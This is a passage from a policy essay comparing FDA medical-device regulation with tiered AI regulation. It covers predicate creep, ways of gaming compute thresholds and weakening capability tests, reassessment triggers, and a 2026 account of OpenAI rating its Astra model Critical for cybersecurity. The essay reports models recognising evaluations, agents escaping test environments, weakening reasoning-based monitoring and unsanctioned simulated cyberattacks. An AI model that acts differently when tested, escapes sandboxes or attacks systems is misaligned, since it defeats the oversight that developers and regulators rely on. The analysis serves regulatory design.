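A 510(k) application compares a new device with an older one, called the predicate, so its outcome depends partly on which predicate the manufacturer picks. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how manufacturers repeatedly obtain clearance for devices that differ slightly from their predicates, for example in materials, power source or the part of the body they treat. Each step can look reasonable, but if every device in a chain were 5% riskier than the one before, a difference too small for most bench tests to detect, the risk would almost double in 14 steps (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98).

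The best-known example is the metal-on-metal hip, in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain of predicates for one such implant, DePuy's ASR XL, back to devices sold before the 1976 law, and found 95 different devices. FDA had cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without requiring a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) reports that metal-on-metal hips often had repeat-surgery rates at least four times those of traditional hips. Besides the pain and disability of another operation, patients faced an unknown risk from metal ions released into their blood.

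DePuy could use this route without disguising anything, because metal-on-metal hips, though in Class III, were among the older device types that FDA still let through by 510(k) while it settled their class. FDA (2004) cleared another of these hips, the M2a/C2a, 22 days after receiving the application, in a letter that lists it as Class III. Many of the earlier devices in the chain of predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, so clearance meant only that the new hip seemed no worse than its predicate. As Ardaugh and colleagues point out, a manufacturer can even use a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled, unless FDA has formally removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded.

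Long chains are also common in surgical mesh, which surgeons implant to support weak tissue. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015, of which 74 named their predicates. A typical mesh cited only one predicate, but tracing the chain back through about seven generations turned up a median of 33 ancestors per mesh, and one mesh had 165. These counts are too low because 128 of the records gave no information on predicates.

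A long chain of predicates makes the reasoning behind a device's clearance hard to check. In *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, Pai and Mordaunt (2021) note that such chains can quickly obscure how a manufacturer established that its device was equivalent. A long chain doesn't prove that a device is dangerous, since 33 nearly identical meshes in a row might all be safe.

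Recall studies give a better idea of the harm. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 in which FDA thought the fault could cause serious harm or death. Of the devices involved, 80 (71%) had come through the 510(k) process and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. The lighter 510(k) review had therefore let through most of the devices later found to have very serious faults. Because far more devices use the 510(k) route, these figures don't show that a typical 510(k) device is more dangerous than a typical device with premarket approval.

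*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that were subject to FDA's most serious type of recall between 2017 and 2021. It traced the predicates of 127, and 56 of those (44%) had relied on a predicate with the same type of recall. Compared with matched controls, recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to lead to a later device with such a recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Part of this may be because some technologies are difficult to make safe, so successive versions fail whether or not they copy one another. Even so, a recalled predicate is a strong enough warning sign that FDA should demand independent evidence before accepting it.

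In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which FDA had asked to review the 510(k) process, concluded that it could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness while its standard was equivalence to an earlier device, called a predicate. The Institute recommended replacing the process, but did not conclude that devices already on the market were generally unsafe. FDA kept the process, but in 2023 it proposed that manufacturers avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

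AI has made the question more pressing. According to Kim, 96% of AI-enabled medical devices came through 510(k), and annual FDA authorisations of these devices rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024. Kim considers substantial equivalence incompatible with machine learning. That is probably too strong for narrow products, since FDA can test two tumour-measuring programs on the same set of scans. But two programs with the same average accuracy may fail on different patients, and nobody can find out which ones by comparing the programs' designs. Each comparison in the chain therefore needs better evidence than it would for a metal plate.

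Developers of general-purpose models don't need predicates, but their models could drift in a similar way if they test each release only for changes since the last one. The remedy is to compare every model with a fixed threshold or a fixed reference model, and to repeat the full assessment once many small changes add up to a large one.

### Changing the measured quantity

In the EU, many surgically inserted devices are in Class IIa if doctors leave them in the body for up to 30 days and in Class IIb if they stay longer. A manufacturer could therefore try to keep a catheter in Class IIa by labeling it for 20 days and telling doctors to replace it with an identical one. To prevent this, the EU's device regulation adds up the days whenever the manufacturer intends a device to be replaced immediately with another of the same type.

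Compute thresholds need similar rules about what to add up. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate training compute as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 16 trillion tokens therefore needs

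6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations

A model that would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations with about 16.7 trillion training tokens would fall 4% below it with 16 trillion. Stopping there would barely reduce the model's capability but could spare the developer the extra duties that apply at the threshold.

Efficient design can lower the count much further, even when the developer isn't trying to avoid a rule. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold, yet it competed with the leading models of the time. Mistakenly counting all the parameters would have given 6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold.

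*Distillation* weakens the connection between compute and capability even more. A small "student" model trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" can gain some of the teacher's abilities with much less compute. If the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a student with 20 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take only 1.2 × 10²⁴.

The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, say that the count should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If the teacher had 500 billion parameters and wrote one trillion of the student's tokens, this would add about 10²⁴ operations (2 × 500 billion × 1 trillion). The total of 2.2 × 10²⁴ would still be less than a quarter of the threshold. The recitals don't mention the compute used to train the teacher. Counting all of it would put this student well over the threshold, but would also put many small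 and harmless models over it because they had learned from a large one.

Training after the main run also counts toward the threshold, because the recitals include fine-tuning. If the developer of the 9.6 × 10²⁴ model used another 5 × 10²³ operations to improve its reasoning, the total would be 1.01 × 10²⁵, and the model would cross the threshold. But the recitals cover only work done before deployment. A reasoning model can often give better answers if it works on a problem for longer, and the compute it uses to do so doesn't count.

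If developers were deliberately avoiding the threshold, their models should bunch just below it, as reported incomes sometimes bunch below a tax threshold. Nobody appears to have shown that this is happening. Bunching would be hard to detect, because many developers keep their figures secret, and an outside estimate that may be wrong by a factor of two can't distinguish 0.96 × 10²⁵ from 1.04 × 10²⁵.

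A model may also fall below the compute threshold without its developer trying to game it. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Three months later Meta released a model above the threshold, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so it almost certainly wasn't trying to stay below it.

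The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold reduces the incentive to stop just short of it, but the Commission has to know that such models exist. It could require developers to report every training run above, for example, 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and then test a sample of the models for dangerous capabilities. Auditors could check the reported figures against chip-use records and electricity bills, which are harder to falsify than a developer's summary.

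### Weakening the test

Capability tests are a more direct measure of danger than compute is, but their results depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out everything a model can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. Testers who allow it one attempt will usually see it fail. A criminal who can try 20 times, and can tell when it has worked, has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). Better instructions, more time and extra tools can raise that chance further.

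A developer can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything by stopping its tests early. Deliberate under-testing is very hard to prove because from outside it looks just like haste or inexperience. Developers should have to put at least as much time, money and expertise into elicitation as a serious attacker plausibly would. They should also have to state how much they put in, because a low score is hard to interpret without that information.

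Regulators can also compare a company's scores on the tests it advertises, which it wants to be high, with its scores on tests for dangerous abilities, which it wants to be low. The two kinds of test often draw on the same skills. If a company's launch announcement reports outstanding results in laboratory biology but its safety report finds little ability to help with biological weapons, the regulator should ask for an explanation. There may be a good one, such as training that makes the model refuse, but refusal is a safeguard and should not count as a lack of capability.

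The model itself can also affect the result. A pathogen doesn't behave differently because a committee puts it in Risk Group 2, so biosafety offers no precedent for this problem. The closest precedent comes from the car industry. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed cars to recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution only during those tests. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, for instance because the scenarios testers invent don't look much like ordinary use.

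Testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, have seen models write that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't prove that suspecting a test makes a model behave better. Many people would also guess that an artificial scenario was a test and carry on as usual.

Good results are less reassuring when the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose testers run 500 cases and see no bad behaviour, but the model voices suspicion in 96% of them. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of bad behaviour in such cases is below 0.6%. But if suspicion might affect its behaviour, only the 20 cases in which it voiced none are useful, and 20 good results are compatible with a rate as high as 14%. Even some of those 20 may not be useful,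 since a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

More realistic scenarios would help, as would checking samples of the model's real work after release. To check for dangerous abilities, testers can also briefly train a copy of the model on the relevant kind of task. If its score jumps after very little training, the model could probably already do the task and the original test missed it. Until such checks exist, a regulator should treat a good result from a suspicious model as weak evidence and keep the precautions it would have required without the test.

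### Which countermeasures are worth having

*Anti-avoidance clauses* let a regulator judge a product by what it does rather than by its form. The AI Act has one for Article 6(3). According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, national authorities can evaluate a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk, reclassify it and demand corrective action. The provider also faces a fine if the authorities establish that it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. Requiring proof of motive only for the fine is sensible, because motive is hard to prove, as the Acclarent trial showed, and an authority shouldn't need to prove it to correct a classification. However, such clauses create uncertainty, because an honest company can follow the wording of a rule and still find that the regulator classifies its product differently. The regulator therefore needs to publish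 examples and answer questions before a launch.

Using several criteria at once makes gaming harder, because a capability test or a count of users can still catch a developer that keeps its compute low. But each extra criterion catches some harmless models. If four independent criteria each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, together they flag about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). This is another reason to use compute only as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues advise.

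*Outside testing* is the best protection against half-hearted elicitation, as long as the developer doesn't choose the testers or see all the tests beforehand. It helps less with models that recognise tests, since an outsider's scenario may be just as artificial. Good testers are also scarce. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that FDA-style evaluation works most directly on finished applications, because it may be impossible to identify in advance all the harm a general-purpose model could do. For those models, the institute would at least require clear documentation, including details of the training data, so that whoever tests an application knows what it is built on.

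*Random audits and penalties* need to be considered together, because a fine won't deter a company that doesn't expect to be caught. Most breaches of the AI Act carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion could save €20 million by misclassifying a system. Its maximum fine would be €300 million, so cheating would pay whenever the chance of a fine was below about 7% (20 ÷ 300). If an audit exposes a misclassification half the time, the authority would have to audit more than 13% of systems each year to remove the incentive, and more if courts usually impose less than the maximum.

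Fines work less well on smaller companies. The 2026 amendments limit fines for "small mid-caps", companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized, to whichever of the two amounts is lower. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would therefore pay at most €3 million. That would not deter it from cheating to save €20 million, even if it were certain to be caught.

A regulator can deter such a company by threatening to take its product off the market. The AI Now Institute attributes much of FDA's power to its control over which products may be sold, and says this power drops considerably once a product is on sale. Most AI products can be sold without a regulator's approval. The institute also complains that large technology firms budget for fines. Its report predates the new EU powers, which are tougher. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can enter a company's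 premises in the Union, copy its records, question staff and order access to its software. A company that obstructs an inspection can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does so. For the company with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be up to about €1.4 million a day.

If a regulator could add only one new measure, random audits would probably be the best choice. They work against all four kinds of gaming and don't depend on a whistleblower or an accident to raise suspicion. The sample should include systems that their developers have placed in the lowest tier or outside the rules, because an inspector who checks only high-tier systems will never examine the ones whose developers gamed the classification. It would also help to fine companies less if they report misclassifications before an audit, since many will be honest mistakes.

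## Moving a system to a higher tier when it gains capabilities

A classification made honestly can still go out of date. A pacemaker works in much the same way ten years after its approval, but an AI system can gain abilities within weeks of its last test, sometimes through changes that its developer never sees.

### What can change after classification

The most obvious way for a system to gain capabilities is more training. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance alone would give the newer of two equally capable versions a lead at least this large about 13% of the time. But the newer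 version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at an industrial simulation that no earlier model had completed. A register that listed models only by name would not have shown the change.

A system can also become more dangerous while the model stays the same. In the table, the deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use, and scaffolding is software that helps a model plan and use tools.

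| Change | Example | Who sees it first |
|---|---|---|
| More training | A new version appears behind the same product name | The developer |
| Better prompting or scaffolding | An engineer finds instructions that double the success rate | Whoever wrote them |
| New tools | A mailbox assistant gains access to the payment system | The deployer |
| Wider permissions | An agent that used to draft refunds can now issue them | The deployer |
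| New evidence about old abilities | A tester finds a skill that the developer missed | The tester |

A developer that hosts its own model may see which tools the model calls, but it usually can't tell whether a person approves each call. The deployer knows this, but may not know that the developer has changed the model. If the deployer runs a downloaded copy on its own computers, the developer sees nothing. Both should therefore have a duty to reassess what they control and to tell each other what they find. This would be easier for a bank that used Hsu and colleagues' scheme, because its records would already list each agent's model version and tools.

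When new evidence shows that a system already had an ability, the regulator should treat the discovery like any other gain in capability, because criminals can use the ability no matter how long the system has had it. Such evidence is easy to neglect because the system itself hasn't changed.

### What should trigger a reassessment

A fixed interval is the easiest trigger to enforce, since anyone can check a date. But the same interval applies to a model that has not changed and to one that its developer has retrained twice.

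Tying tests to growth in training compute avoids this. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests whenever a model's effective compute grew fourfold, even partway through a training run. The policy's safety buffer was sixfold, so testers could be wrong by a factor of only 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) before a model became dangerous between tests. A compute trigger doesn't prompt new tests when a model gets new tools or wider permissions.

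A *material change* trigger covers those, but somebody has to decide which changes are material. The deployer could settle most cases in advance with a short list of material changes, such as adding any tool with irreversible effects, adding any new group of users, or removing human approval from any step. Software could then block an agent with an unlisted tool from running until someone reassessed it.

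Incidents reveal what the other triggers missed, though sometimes only after harm has occurred. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters where advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could safely resume (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

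The triggers work best together, with the fixed interval as a backstop. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties like these, while the company's High and Critical thresholds are in its separate Preparedness Framework.

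### How far models can advance between tests

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. (The tasks are mostly software work, and METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person.) If the doubling time is *d* months, then after *t* months task length has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d)

At this rate, the length of task that the best model can handle grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. If the best model could handle a ten-hour task when tested, its successors could handle an 18-hour task three months later and a 32-hour task after six months.

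The doubling time is uncertain. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Doubling time | Growth in one month | In three months | In six months |
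|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |

A regulator can also work backwards from its safety margin. If the margin can absorb growth by a factor of *m*, the longest safe interval between tests is d × log₂(m). At METR's rate, a margin that covers a doubling allows 3.6 months between tests, and one that covers 1.5-fold growth allows 2.1 months. These figures are a rough guide because task length does not measure danger. A model far below a threshold can triple its task length without coming close to it, while one just below may need only a small improvement to cross it.

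Anthropic had good reason to lengthen the interval between its capability tests from three months to six in October 2024, since hurried tests can miss abilities that thorough ones would find. But in early 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling about every seven months, which implied 1.8-fold growth in six months. Models now advance that much in three months, so Anthropic would have to return to a three-month interval to keep the amount of change between tests roughly at the level it set in 2024.

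Anthropic's present policy partly does this. It requires Risk Reports every three to six months, and a separate published analysis when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

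Thirty days is a short enough delay, but it begins only when Anthropic decides that the risks are significantly greater. Each regular report may also describe the position up to 30 days before publication, so the last full assessment can be seven months out of date by the time the next one appears. At METR's rate, task length would grow 3.8-fold in those seven months.

A developer could test both frequently and thoroughly by running a cheap automated test every month, and a full assessment whenever the cheap test showed a jump or six months had passed since the last full assessment. AISI has released a tool called optstop that could reduce the cost by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough.

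### Approving device changes in advance

The Congressional Research Service notes that FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. If the manufacturer changes the device, FDA generally requires another submission, such as a new 510(k) application or a supplement to the premarket approval.

A change to a cleared device requires a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. FDA's 2017 guidance turns this into a series of questions for software. A manufacturer doesn't need new clearance for an update that only strengthens cybersecurity or restores the software to its cleared specification. The manufacturer probably does need clearance if the update creates a new risk of serious harm, changes a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects clinical performance.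 The manufacturer answers these questions itself and keeps its reasoning on file for inspectors.

Requiring a new submission for changes to a device works badly for software that learns from new data. FDA aims to review 510(k) submissions within 90 days, so a company that retrained its product every month would always be waiting for permission to release an old version. In 2019 FDA therefore proposed the *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025.

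Suppose a company sells software that counts irregular heartbeats. Its plan might let the company retrain the software on recordings from new brands of sensor. The company would test each new version on 5,000 recordings that the developers had never seen, and release that version only if it found at least 95% of the irregular rhythms and did no worse than before for any age group. The plan could not let the software start recommending blood thinners, because that would be a new intended use.

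Congress also prevented these plans from making predicate creep worse. A competitor can use as a predicate only the version of the device that FDA originally cleared, before any changes under the plan.

### Whether a change plan could cover a general-purpose model

A plan for the heartbeat software works because the company knows what retraining is supposed to improve and can measure whether it did. The developer of a general-purpose model can list the changes it plans to make, such as training for longer on programming tasks, but not everything the model will learn from them. For example, a model that gets better at programming can also get better at hacking.

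The plan could specify limits instead of changes. A developer could update its model freely if each version scored below a fixed mark on tests of dangerous abilities, refused at least as many harmful requests as the last one, and had no new tools. If a version failed any condition, the permission would end and the developer would need a full assessment. Such a plan could cover bug fixes, changes of tone and cheaper ways to run the same model, but it should not cover a new generation of models, which may have abilities that nobody thought to test. It would also stop working once a model got full marks on the tests, because later versions could improve without scoring higher.

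Deployments are better candidates for such a plan. A hospital that uses a model to decide which emergency patients to see first knows what the model is for, which tools it has and which mistakes matter most. The plan could let the hospital adopt new versions that pass the hospital's own tests, while the developer and regulator separately assess the model itself.

### Substantial modification in the EU

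The EU AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems. The provider must repeat its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes the provider planned and documented beforehand don't count, even if the system keeps learning after sale. FDA must accept a manufacturer's plan, but for most uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to accept the plan.

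A customer who substantially modifies a system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. This is sensible because the customer may be the only one who knows about the change. Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason not to improve old systems.

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach this level.

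Some of the most dangerous modifications need far less. In the experiment that Toh and Jain cite, researchers removed a model's safety training for less than $200. At $2 an hour, that would pay for 100 hours on a chip that performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second:

100 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations

This is about one ten-thousandth of the amount needed to make the modifier a provider. A better rule would also depend on whether the modification removed safeguards or added a dangerous ability.

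### How long it took to reclassify one device

The FDA can move a whole type of device to a higher class, but the process can be very slow. One example is surgical mesh inserted through the vagina to support pelvic organs that have slipped out of place. The FDA first cleared a mesh for this operation in 2002, as a Class II device through the 510(k) route.

FDA received more than 1,000 reports of complications in three years, some of them about mesh for incontinence, and warned doctors in October 2008. Surgeons still implanted the products in about 75,000 American women in 2010. In 2011 FDA said that serious complications were not rare, and its advisers recommended moving the products to Class III. In 2012 FDA ordered manufacturers to study the safety of their products. It proposed the change of class in 2014 and made it final in January 2016, more than seven years after its first warning.

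Even then, the mesh stayed on sale. FDA gave manufacturers 30 months to apply for premarket approval, and those that applied could keep selling while it reviewed their evidence. Many companies had already left the market. In April 2019 FDA decided that the last two manufacturers, Boston Scientific and Coloplast, had not shown that their products were safe and effective, and ordered them to stop selling. FDA did not advise women whose mesh was causing no problems to have it removed, since removal can require several difficult operations.

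FDA had reason to be careful, since it had to consult advisers and consider comments before imposing an expensive requirement on a lawful product, and some women might have benefited from the mesh. But at the rate METR currently measures, the length of tasks AI models can complete would have doubled 24 times between FDA's first warning and the mesh's reclassification. An AI regulator would need the power to impose temporary safeguards before it settles on a permanent tier.

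### How OpenAI moved Astra to Critical

OpenAI followed roughly that order in 2026, but took weeks instead of years. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Earlier models had reached only High. The test results were a few days old and the company had reached its conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and said government agencies would help test it.

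*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading lab slowed down because of what its own AI could do. It also reports that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. These escapes gave the company a strong reason to act on suspicion alone.

On 18 August OpenAI described the broader slowdown, including the two-week training pause. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other Astra projects were waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research due to move first. OpenAI also said it would rework its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and release, and to give more weight to where a model operates.

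The new monitoring checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If it raises a top-priority alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors (running the models, not training them). Its share of OpenAI's total computing must be smaller than the "fifth of the machine" Constantin described. If the monitored work used half of the total, the monitoring would add about 10%.

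OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement. Astra had scored 100% on a hacking benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system.

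*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, also reports large gains, with success on Irregular's hard challenges rising from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category, so a model rated Critical is still some way from being able to break into every system.

The higher rating also affected honest customers. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly, but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. More defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also mistakenly interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

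More evidence came after the rating, in OpenAI's safety report on the model (its system card), dated 3 September. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the card reports a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on that reasoning, so one safeguard had become less reliable when the company needed it more.

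At the end of September, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra had done better in OpenAI's own tests. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Both results can be right, because the scenarios differed. But a developer should plan its safeguards around the worse result, since a model that behaves well in most situations can still do serious damage in the others.

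AISI published its strongest evidence on 1 December. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that the network had no deliberately planted way in. The table gives the results reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is a later version that OpenAI released in November, also rated Critical.

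| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a configuration error gave the models extra access at the start. These results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with Astra. AISI still concluded that the results supported the Critical rating for both models.

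This support came 116 days after OpenAI's first announcement. If the company had waited for it before adding safeguards, a very capable model would have stayed under the weaker rules for almost four months. The institute's chief executive had expected Zero Energy to last much longer as a test. But at the doubling time AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete would have roughly doubled while the institute was building the test.

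The results also show that tiers don't capture capability gains once a model has reached the top one. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, and at two-fifths of the cost, but OpenAI has no tier above Critical. The developer of a top-tier model therefore has to keep strengthening the safeguards as the model's successors improve, even though the tier stays the same.

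### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could restrict Astra because it controlled the copies. A developer that hosts its model can monitor its use, block suspicious accounts, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain explain that the developer can do none of this with copies of the weights that others have downloaded. A regulator can still move the model to a higher tier, but the owners of those copies may never hear about the change, and some will ignore it.

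Tests of the original model also reveal little about modified copies. Users can retrain a model, combine it with others, compress it to run on cheaper computers, or connect it to tools, and then publish the result for others to change again. Researchers have also removed safeguards from hosted models through a developer's own retraining service, but in that case the developer can detect the attempt and withdraw access.

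Published weights also let people use models privately, adapt them to neglected languages, study them independently and avoid depending on a few large companies. Toh and Jain want to keep these benefits for less capable models but oppose publishing the weights of the most capable ones. Before any release, they would test whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away, and provisionally move a model that fails up one tier. This is a sensible precaution, though it can't cover every later modification.

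If a published model turned out to be too dangerous, a regulator could order websites to remove the weights and forbid companies from running it for customers. That would make the model harder to get, but private copies would remain, and people could copy them again. FDA faced a similar limit with surgical mesh, since it could stop sales but not undo the operations.

Delay is also a problem when other developers publish the weights of models with similar abilities. AISI found earlier in 2026 that open-weight models were closer to the best closed models on cybersecurity than in 2025, when they had lagged by 6 to 10 months. It cautioned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability. Epoch AI put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October. If it stays that wide, by about March 2027 anyone may be able to download a model with the abilities Astra had in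 August 2026.

A developer that hosts its model needs a safety margin that lasts until the next test. Before publishing the weights, the developer needs a margin large enough to cover every improvement in tools and training that people might apply for as long as copies exist, and nobody knows how to calculate that margin.

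## Lowering a tier or relaxing its requirements

A regulator that moves systems to a higher tier on suspicion will move many harmless ones. Under the C/H rule for doubtful cases, a 1% chance of danger can justify expensive safeguards, so as many as 99 of every 100 systems that enter on those grounds may turn out not to need them. If ten such systems enter the tier each year and none leaves, the same few reviewers will have fifty to watch after five years. Allowing systems to move back down also makes it easier to move them up, because a mistake then leads to some months of unnecessary safeguards instead of permanent ones.

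But pressure from industry is also most visible when a regulator considers lowering a tier or relaxing its requirements. A company knows fairly precisely how much a lighter tier would save it. FDA's standard fee for premarket approval is 22 times its fee for 510(k) clearance, and a clinical trial can cost far more than either. Most of the people whom the stricter tier protects don't know that it does, so few of them write to the regulator. Companies also have the most reason to fight a rule just before it takes effect, though they can easily support it when it is years away.

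### How FDA moved detection software down a class

For device types that came onto the market after 1976, FDA can lower the class on its own initiative or when a manufacturer or importer petitions for it. FDA must show that the lower class's controls would be enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective. It publishes a proposed order with its reasons, takes public comments, and then issues a final order. The scientific evidence it relies on must be public, so it can't base the decision on trade secrets or the contents of a pending application. It may reinterpret old data if medical science or its legal powers have changed.

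Computer-aided detection software went through this procedure. It marks places on a medical image that a radiologist should look at again, and isn't meant to diagnose anyone or decide which patients come first. FDA approved the first such product for mammograms in June 1998, in Class III. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018) proposed Class II for software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, lesions on breast ultrasound, nodules on chest X-rays or decay on dental X-rays.

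FDA relied on two meetings of its outside advisers, four published papers, its experience of reviewing these products, and their safety record. In the previous ten years, it had received no reports of injuries or malfunctions, and there had been only one recall, of a product that a company had distributed without approval. Similar software for CT scans was already in Class II and had never been recalled. FDA concluded that similar controls should work for both.

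The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the software fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the patient may not learn of her cancer until a year later, and probably nobody will report the software. *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (US health department (HHS) and FDA, 2021) similarly notes, in another case, that a device's inaccurate readings can lead doctors to wrong decisions without showing up in the database of adverse events.

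FDA's four papers also didn't include the largest recent study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015), which used more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists. The software did not improve any measure of accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Mammography software of this kind was in Class III at the time, so the strictest class had not ensured that it helped patients. But the result was also a good reason to ask for evidence from real use before relaxing any requirements.

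In place of premarket approval, FDA wrote special controls for each risk it had identified.

| Risk | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
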